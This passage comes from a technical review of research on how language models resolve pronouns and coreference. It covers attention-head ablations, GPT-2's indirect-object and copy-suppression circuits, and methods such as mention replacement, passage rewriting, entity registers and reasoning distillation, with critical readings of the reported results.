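The concept-level results are clearer. Removing 11 heads from OLMo-2-1B cut its accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by only 0.07. A score of 0.16 is below chance, so the remaining heads must have favoured a wrong pronoun. Llama-3.1-8B lost no more accuracy than it did from removing random heads, perhaps because it uses more heads to resolve pronouns.

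However, these texts were unusually easy. The six models started with accuracies of 80% to 100% on them, compared with 43% to 80% on RUFF items with one distractor. In the paper's example for this test, the right answer is "he". If that was also the right answer in most of the other texts, some of the removed heads might have supported "he" in general, not the link between the technician and "he".

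The token-level route usually involved many heads, each with a small effect, but in Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. Trinley and colleagues take this as a sign that the two routes compete, and that without the head that copies the latest pronoun, the model can use the concept-level route to reach the right answer.

The published example doesn't fit this explanation well. It puts the customer first, so the latest pronoun is the technician's "he". Recency copying would therefore give the right answer, and removing a head that does it shouldn't help. The example also names "she", the customer's pronoun, as the one the test tracks. If the score counted "she" as the answer, the rise to 0.90 would mean the model got worse. The head evidently has a large effect on the choice, but researchers should repeat the test on texts where the latest pronoun is clearly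 the wrong one.

All these experiments used short English texts built from templates, with at most one distractor sentence and only the pronouns "he", "she" and "they". The results can't show whether the balance between the mechanisms changes when the antecedent is several pages back. Trinley and colleagues also accept that a single mechanism they didn't consider might explain the answers as well as their mixture of mechanisms does.

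### How GPT-2 avoids a repeated name

None of the three hypotheses includes a step that actively lowers the probability of the competing antecedent. The best-known evidence for such a step comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

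They traced the answer to a circuit, a small set of connected components that does most of the work. It has 26 attention heads and works roughly as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared. Duplicate-token heads look straight back to the first "John". Induction heads reach the same conclusion from the word after it, where an earlier head has left a record of "John".
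2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this information from the second "John". They change what later heads search for, so that those heads pay less attention to "John".
3. Name mover heads search the sentence for a name. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the second step by replacing the signal from the S-inhibition heads with one from a sentence about three unrelated people. The name mover heads then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The signal contains both the identity of the name to avoid and its position, and the position information had the greater effect.

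The circuit reproduced 87% of the model's average preference for "Mary", measured as the difference between the two names' scores before softmax. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads, other heads took over and the preference fell by only 5%. Similar backup heads could hide a head's importance in other experiments, including those on pronouns. Wang and colleagues disabled heads by replacing each one's output with an average, because they found that setting it to zero, as Trinley and colleagues later did, gave noisy results.

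The circuit distinguishes the two names by repetition, so repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives the drink. GPT-2 small then ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", but the researchers did not work out exactly how the errors arose.

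This strategy wouldn't help a model much with the archive passage. The text names both Marta and Ines twice before "She", so a model can't use repetition to tell which name to avoid.

### A head that suppresses right and wrong answers alike

Wang and colleagues also found two heads in GPT-2 small that lowered the score of whichever name they attended to, usually the correct answer, "Mary". In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads on ordinary web text and found that it does much the same with all kinds of words.

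Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" in the text, and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this process copy suppression. When they removed everything else from the head's behaviour, what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

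The copy suppression head responds to the word that the earlier layers predict, regardless of whom the word refers to. If those layers wrongly predict the taxpayer's "their", the head should help by lowering it, but it should also lower "her" when they correctly predict that word. In the sentence about Mary and John, it lowers the right name, but not enough to change the answer. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may keep the model from copying too readily or being overconfident, but they don't claim to know why the heads form.

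The head also complicates experiments that remove other components. If researchers disable the heads that copy "Mary", copy suppression has less to suppress, which offsets part of the loss. In this task, the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation.

### When suppression fails

A circuit that explains a model's correct answers may not explain its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of the Mary and John type and found 884 errors. The published circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. For most of the model's other errors, the circuit gave the right name.

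The researchers then looked for missing parts of the circuit by adding back the outputs of heads at 63 combinations of head and position. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which GPT-2 small had got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of these errors and the larger one reproduced 169 (75%), while agreement on the right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors.

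For the 137 newly reproduced errors, Zhang and colleagues put the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads into the original circuit. This alone made the circuit choose the wrong name in 120 cases. The heads should have steered attention away from "John", but their signal increased attention to that name.

The object in the sentence was partly responsible for the errors, although it has no bearing on who receives it. When the researchers replaced the information from a word like "bone" with information from "snack", the larger circuit gave the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated this but held the S-inhibition signal fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. In 35 of the 137 cases, the error could also arise because early layers changed how the right name was represented, which made the name harder for later heads to retrieve.

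This is good evidence that faulty suppression can make a model choose the wrong person. Faulty suppression accounts for just over half of the errors in the test (120 of 225). But the errors are rare, the sentences are short, and the model picks between only two names, one of which it has just seen twice. The decisive swap was also made in the reduced circuit, not the full model.

Later studies of this task have mostly varied the models or the repetition of names, not the number of people. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the GPT-2 circuit on prompts that repeat both names. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) added models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. Both used only short prompts with two names.

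### Has anyone shown this for pronouns?

Studies of pronoun circuits mostly leave out suppression. One early example, by Mathwin and colleagues, examined how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Dave is the only person in the sentence, so the model has no competing antecedent to suppress. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), some heads attended to the name and later heads attended to "is", which carried the information about gender to the end of the sentence. The MLPs, which process one token at a time, mattered more than in the Mary and John task.

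*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) came closer to ordinary pronoun resolution. It extracted a circuit from Llama-3-8B for sentences from WinoBias, a collection in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people named by occupation. Each prompt ended with "The pronoun ... refers to the", which the model had to complete. The study focused mainly on how well a small circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour. As the GPT-2 results show, a circuit can do this well overall and still miss most of the errors.

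Dang and colleagues found a circuit in Qwen3-1.7B that handles sentences with three people, and it seems to work differently from the one in GPT-2. The model can continue "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" with "them" or "her". The researchers replaced parts of the relevant heads' input with those from a sentence about Mary and her bike. Changing what the heads searched for had no effect on the probability of "them", but changing the information they found at "sister" lowered it sharply. In GPT-2, suppression works by changing the search. The two results don't conflict because Dang and colleagues tested whether the model refers to one person or two, not whether it chooses Mary or another candidate.

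Even when a head attends to the right antecedent, the model may not use that information. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues changed attention scores in models that translate English into German and French. Some heads had no influence on the translation even though they attended to words that could resolve the pronoun, and the models underused other heads. Low attention to a distractor is therefore not enough to show that suppression has worked.

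None of these experiments shows that failed suppression causes pronoun errors. Trinley and colleagues show that models can copy a rival's pronoun, but too little support for the right pronoun would lead to the same mistake as too little suppression of the wrong one. For example, if "her" is correct but scores 2 while "their" scores 3, either raising "her" by 2 or lowering "their" by 2 would put "her" ahead by 1.

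The third pronoun, "his", could help tell these apart. Raising "her" to 4 would make it about 55 times as likely as "his", while lowering "their" would leave "her" about 7 times as likely as "his", as before. Researchers could look for heads that steer attention away from the taxpayer in items the model gets right, then transfer those heads' signal into items it gets wrong. If failed suppression was the cause, the probability of "their" should fall while the ratio of "her" to "his" stays about the same.

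## What changing the text or the training does

If changing the text or the model removes an error, that is a clue to the cause. Suppose a model answers that Marta sealed the sheets in the archive passage, and we change "She sealed all three sheets in plastic" to "Ines sealed all three sheets in plastic." If the model now answers "Ines", the pronoun was the problem. But with the name in place, the model no longer has to find an antecedent several sentences back or choose between two women, so we can't tell from the improvement which of these was harder.

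### Replacing mentions in long documents

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Context Gaps*, automated this kind of change. Their method, Long Question Coreference Adaptation (LQCA), has four steps:

1. A program splits the document into overlapping pieces of up to about 512 tokens. Maverick, the specialised coreference system, groups the mentions within each piece.
2. The program scores each pair of mentions by how consistently Maverick grouped them. If two mentions appear together in ten pieces and Maverick groups them in eight, they score 0.8. A pair that never shares a piece gets the product of the scores along the best chain of mentions connecting them.
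3. The program links pairs that score above 0.9 and picks a representative for each resulting group. This is the group's most frequent mention that isn't a pronoun.
4. It replaces every mention in the group with the representative, and a language model answers questions about the altered document.

The researchers tested five models on nine datasets. The tasks included summarising scientific papers, answering multiple-choice questions and combining facts from several documents. The table gives average scores, which mix accuracy with measures of word overlap.

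| Model | Original text | Original text, step-by-step prompt | Retrieved slices of the text | Mentions replaced (LQCA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 64.6 | 64.3 | 61.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.2 | 61.2 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.8 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.0 | 38.5 | 35.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 37.2 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 38.4 |

LQCA had the highest average for every model. The language model still reads the whole document, and only Maverick works on pieces of it, so LQCA's advantage doesn't come from shortening the text.

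The gains may come more from repeating names than from resolving pronouns. LQCA also replaces descriptions, so "the director" might become "Marta". A question about Marta then shares a word with more of the relevant sentences. GPT-4o's largest gain, 7.5 points, was on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different documents. On questions about science fiction, where telling characters apart should matter, four of the five models scored 0.4 to 2.0 points lower with LQCA than with the original text.

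The method also provides little evidence about distant antecedents. One variant used pieces that didn't overlap and left out the links between them, so it could resolve references only within one piece. It did about as well as the full method in most tests, so most of the benefit came from references with an antecedent at most 512 tokens away.

Liu and colleagues also argue that LQCA helps models use information in the middle of a document. On one dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 6.1 points when the answer was in the middle fifth of the text. But it rose by 5.0 points on that dataset as a whole, so the extra benefit in the middle was small.

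Wrong replacements can do a lot of damage. The researchers randomly changed 5% of the mentions and repeated the test on five datasets. These are the averages across those datasets:

| Model | Original text | Mentions replaced | Mentions replaced, 5% of them wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 65.9 | 70.9 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 67.2 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.2 | 41.3 | 38.6 |

With 5% corruption, all three models did slightly worse than with the original text. A wrong name can be worse than an unclear pronoun, because "Marta sealed all three sheets" contains no sign that it might have been Ines. Maverick also makes its own mistakes, so perfect replacements might have helped more than LQCA did.

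A cleaner experiment would replace only pronouns and compare those near their antecedents with those far from them. If distance is the main difficulty, replacing the faraway pronouns should help more. As a control, researchers could replace pronouns that have no bearing on the question.

### Rewriting short passages

Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accuracy*, had GPT-4o-mini replace pronouns and other unclear references in short passages. They tested seven open models on questions about the original and rewritten versions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.3 points. The changes were larger on Belebele, which has four answer choices, and on SQuAD 2.0, where the model writes a short answer scored by its word overlap with the correct one. The table covers the three model families they tested in two sizes.

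| Model | Belebele, original → rewritten | SQuAD 2.0, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.2 → 83.9 | 64.4 → 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.3 → 91.3 | 55.8 → 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.0 → 85.8 | 29.7 → 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.2 → 90.2 | 39.8 → 79.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3 → 30.7 | 51.9 → 62.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.1 → 54.7 | 76.5 → 84.2 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that smaller models tend to benefit more. This holds for Qwen and Gemma on Belebele, but on SQuAD the larger Llama and Qwen models gained much more than the smaller ones.

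Removing pronouns is unlikely to explain the largest gains. Qwen2.5-7B's SQuAD score doubled, although the rewriting removed only about one pronoun per passage. On BoolQ, the rewriting removed slightly more pronouns per passage but made almost no difference. The SQuAD score depends on the wording of the answer, so the rewritten passages may have led the model to answer more briefly or to use words closer to the expected answer.

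An example from the paper also suggests that something besides pronoun resolution changed. A passage explains that a straight path in space-time looks like a curved line in space, "and it is called the ballistic trajectory of the object." A small Llama model gave the wrong name for this path after reading the original passage and the right one after reading the rewritten version. But the rewritten version kept that "it" and only expanded an abbreviation and replaced later pronouns that referred to a basketball. The model didn't need to resolve any of these to answer the question.

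The rewriting had little effect on search. Jang and colleagues tested eight embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages similar to a question. The largest improvement in any model's overall ranking score was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When splitting the text helps or hurts

Splitting a document into pieces shortens the input, which should reduce dilution, but it can also separate a pronoun from its antecedent. If a search system stores "She sealed all three sheets in plastic" as a separate piece, no one reading that piece alone can tell who "she" is.

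Xu, Xu and Yuan (2025), in *CLAP*, used a language model to split passages by topic, replace unclear references and write questions that could be answered from each piece. They then compared a user's query with the original passages, the pieces or the generated questions. The table gives one embedding model's results on ArguAna, a collection of arguments, as a ranking score out of 100.

| What the system compares with the query | References unresolved | References resolved |
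|---|---|---|
| Pieces of the passages | 35.8 | 36.3 |
| Questions generated from the pieces | 35.7 | 54.6 |

Comparing the query with whole passages scored 50.2. The pieces did worse, and resolving their references recovered only half a point, so broken references were probably not the main reason for the loss. Resolving references helped far more with the generated questions, perhaps because a piece full of unclear pronouns leads to vague questions. These results are about finding passages, so they don't show whether a model can resolve the pronouns when it reads the whole text.

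Splitting the task can also help for reasons unrelated to reference. *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* (2025) describes a language model that produced words that weren't in the document when it had to label all the mentions at once. Having it label one mention at a time reduced the problem. A higher score after such a change might only mean that the model copied the text more reliably, so it wouldn't be evidence for dilution or interference.

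### Training on step-by-step reasoning

Gautam changed the model instead of the text, comparing the six reasoning-trained models with their originals. DeepSeek had made the six by fine-tuning the originals on R1's output, a process called distillation. Of the 800,000 training examples, 600,000 were about mathematics, code or logic, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.

Accuracy rose significantly on all six test sets, with an average relative gain of 31%, enough to take a model from 42% to 55%, for example. Three of the sets test pronoun resolution (GAP, KnowRef-60K and WinoPron), and three test pronoun fidelity (MISGENDERED, RUFF with no distractor and RUFF with one distractor).

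On KnowRef-60K, as on RUFF with one distractor, the distilled models mostly scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Gautam presents these accuracies in charts, without exact figures. The scoring program accepted an answer only if it contained the right name or pronoun and not the rival one, so an original model could score below 50% by rambling or mentioning both candidates. Learning to give a single answer could then raise its score to about 50% without making it any better at telling the candidates apart.

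Five of the six original models had no instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, had a relative gain of 68% after distillation. The only original model with instruction tuning, Llama-3.3-70B, gained less on pronoun resolution and got worse on MISGENDERED and on RUFF without distractors. Part of the average gain must therefore come from learning to follow instructions. Gautam's hand annotations support this, since incomplete and ambiguous answers almost disappeared after distillation.

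To separate the effects of distillation and instruction tuning, Gautam also tested Qwen models that had been instruction-tuned but not distilled. On pronoun resolution, distillation improved the original models much more than instruction tuning did, so it probably taught them something beyond following instructions. Instruction tuning helped more on pronoun fidelity. Extra mathematics training made no consistent difference. DeepSeek didn't distill the instruction-tuned models, so Gautam couldn't test whether distillation would have improved them further.

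The distilled models write out their reasoning before answering. Gautam considered the reasoning plausible in 78% of the 116 annotated answers that distillation had corrected. In one example, William wondered who Kenneth was "when he saw the Man City shirt thing". The model replaced "he" with "William", concluded that the result made sense and answered "William". Other reasoning relied on sentence position or on gender stereotypes about names. Plausible reasoning doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way.

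On RUFF, Gautam and colleagues tested ordinary Flan-T5 and Llama-2-chat models with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. It lowered their accuracy compared with asking for the answer directly. Gautam infers that models need training to reason usefully about pronouns and that a prompt alone isn't enough. The contrast between the two studies suggests this, but they used different generations of models, so reasoning training isn't the only difference.

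The success of reasoning training is consistent with several causes of error. By restating that the accountant uses "her", a model moves the right pronoun closer to its answer, which could help with distance or recency copying. Comparing the accountant with the taxpayer might also help it overcome weak binding or poor suppression of the rival. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could have a model copy out the accountant's introduction just before it fills the blank. If this helped as much as full reasoning, having the pronoun nearby would probably be enough. All six test sets use short texts, so we can't tell from the gains whether reasoning helps with antecedents many pages back.

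### Keeping a register of people

A system can also read a document in pieces and keep a register of the people and things it has found so far. Grenander, Cohen and Steedman (2025) built such a system with T0, a 3-billion-parameter model, in *Efficient Seq2seq Coreference Resolution Using Entity Representations*. After labelling about 100 tokens, the system keeps only the mentions, grouped by entity, and optionally a little of the latest text. It moves the most recently mentioned entity to the end of the list.

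They compared this with a version that kept all the earlier text, including its labels, and with one that labelled the whole document at once. The scores are CoNLL F1.

| What the model receives | OntoNotes | LitBank |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document at once | 82.0 | 78.2 |
| One piece at a time, with all earlier text | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| One piece at a time, with the register and 100 tokens of recent text | 78.9 | 79.9 |
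| One piece at a time, with the register only | 78.1 | Not reported |

On both collections, the register scored slightly lower than the version that kept everything. The register removes filler but leaves the competing entities in place, so it should have scored higher if filler were the main problem. This counts against dilution as a major problem in these documents, but LitBank excerpts are only about 2,000 tokens long, so there may have been little dilution to remove. The register also discards useful evidence. For the archive passage, it would list Marta and Ines but omit that Marta was abroad, unless that sentence was still in the recent text.

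On OntoNotes, the system scored lower when it read documents in pieces than when it read them whole, mainly because it missed mentions. Names and definite descriptions such as "the park" made up 76% of the mentions that only the whole-document version found. OntoNotes doesn't label people or things mentioned only once, so a system reading in pieces has to guess at the first mention whether an entity will be mentioned again, and it can't revise that guess later. On LitBank, which does label single mentions, the system scored higher when reading in pieces. The lower score on OntoNotes is therefore poor evidence of trouble with pronouns.

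An early wrong link can make later ones more likely. Suppose the system puts "She" in Marta's entry. That entry now contains a recent "she" and moves to the end of the list, so the next "she" may go there too. If the sentence about Marta being abroad has dropped out of the recent text, the model has nothing left to correct the mistake with. Grenander and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. Researchers could plant one wrong link in the register and count how many later pronouns are linked differently as a result.

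LQCA limits this risk by requiring Maverick to group two mentions consistently across overlapping pieces. But if LQCA joins all groups that share a link, as the description suggests, one wrong link above the threshold could merge two characters throughout a document.

Leaving someone out of the register causes a different error. Guo, Hu and colleagues point out in *Dual Cache for Long Document Neural Coreference Resolution* that systems with limited space sometimes drop an important entity, then assign its later mentions to the wrong one. A larger register might fix this, but that would show only that the old register was too small, not that the model had trouble with distance or similar candidates. In *LlmLink*, Zhu, Wang and He (2025) combine two language models with a shared memory and report better results on long stories than both other language-model systems and fine-tuned systems.

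Newer systems use registers across many documents or conversations, where a wrong link can last much longer. *MemFolder* (2026) reuses entity labels from one conversation to the next and uses them to determine which memories may merge, so one wrong label could combine facts about two people. *Follow the Entities* (2026) describes a safeguard for searching large document collections, which lets the model mark a link as "unresolved" when the document doesn't show whether it is correct.

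Even a correct register helps only if the model uses it well. *ContextFact* (2026) examines nine questions that a Qwen model answered correctly until the system added entity records to its input. In seven of them, the model either looked for a stated answer when it needed to infer one, or focused on details that the records made prominent. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all seven correctly from the same input.
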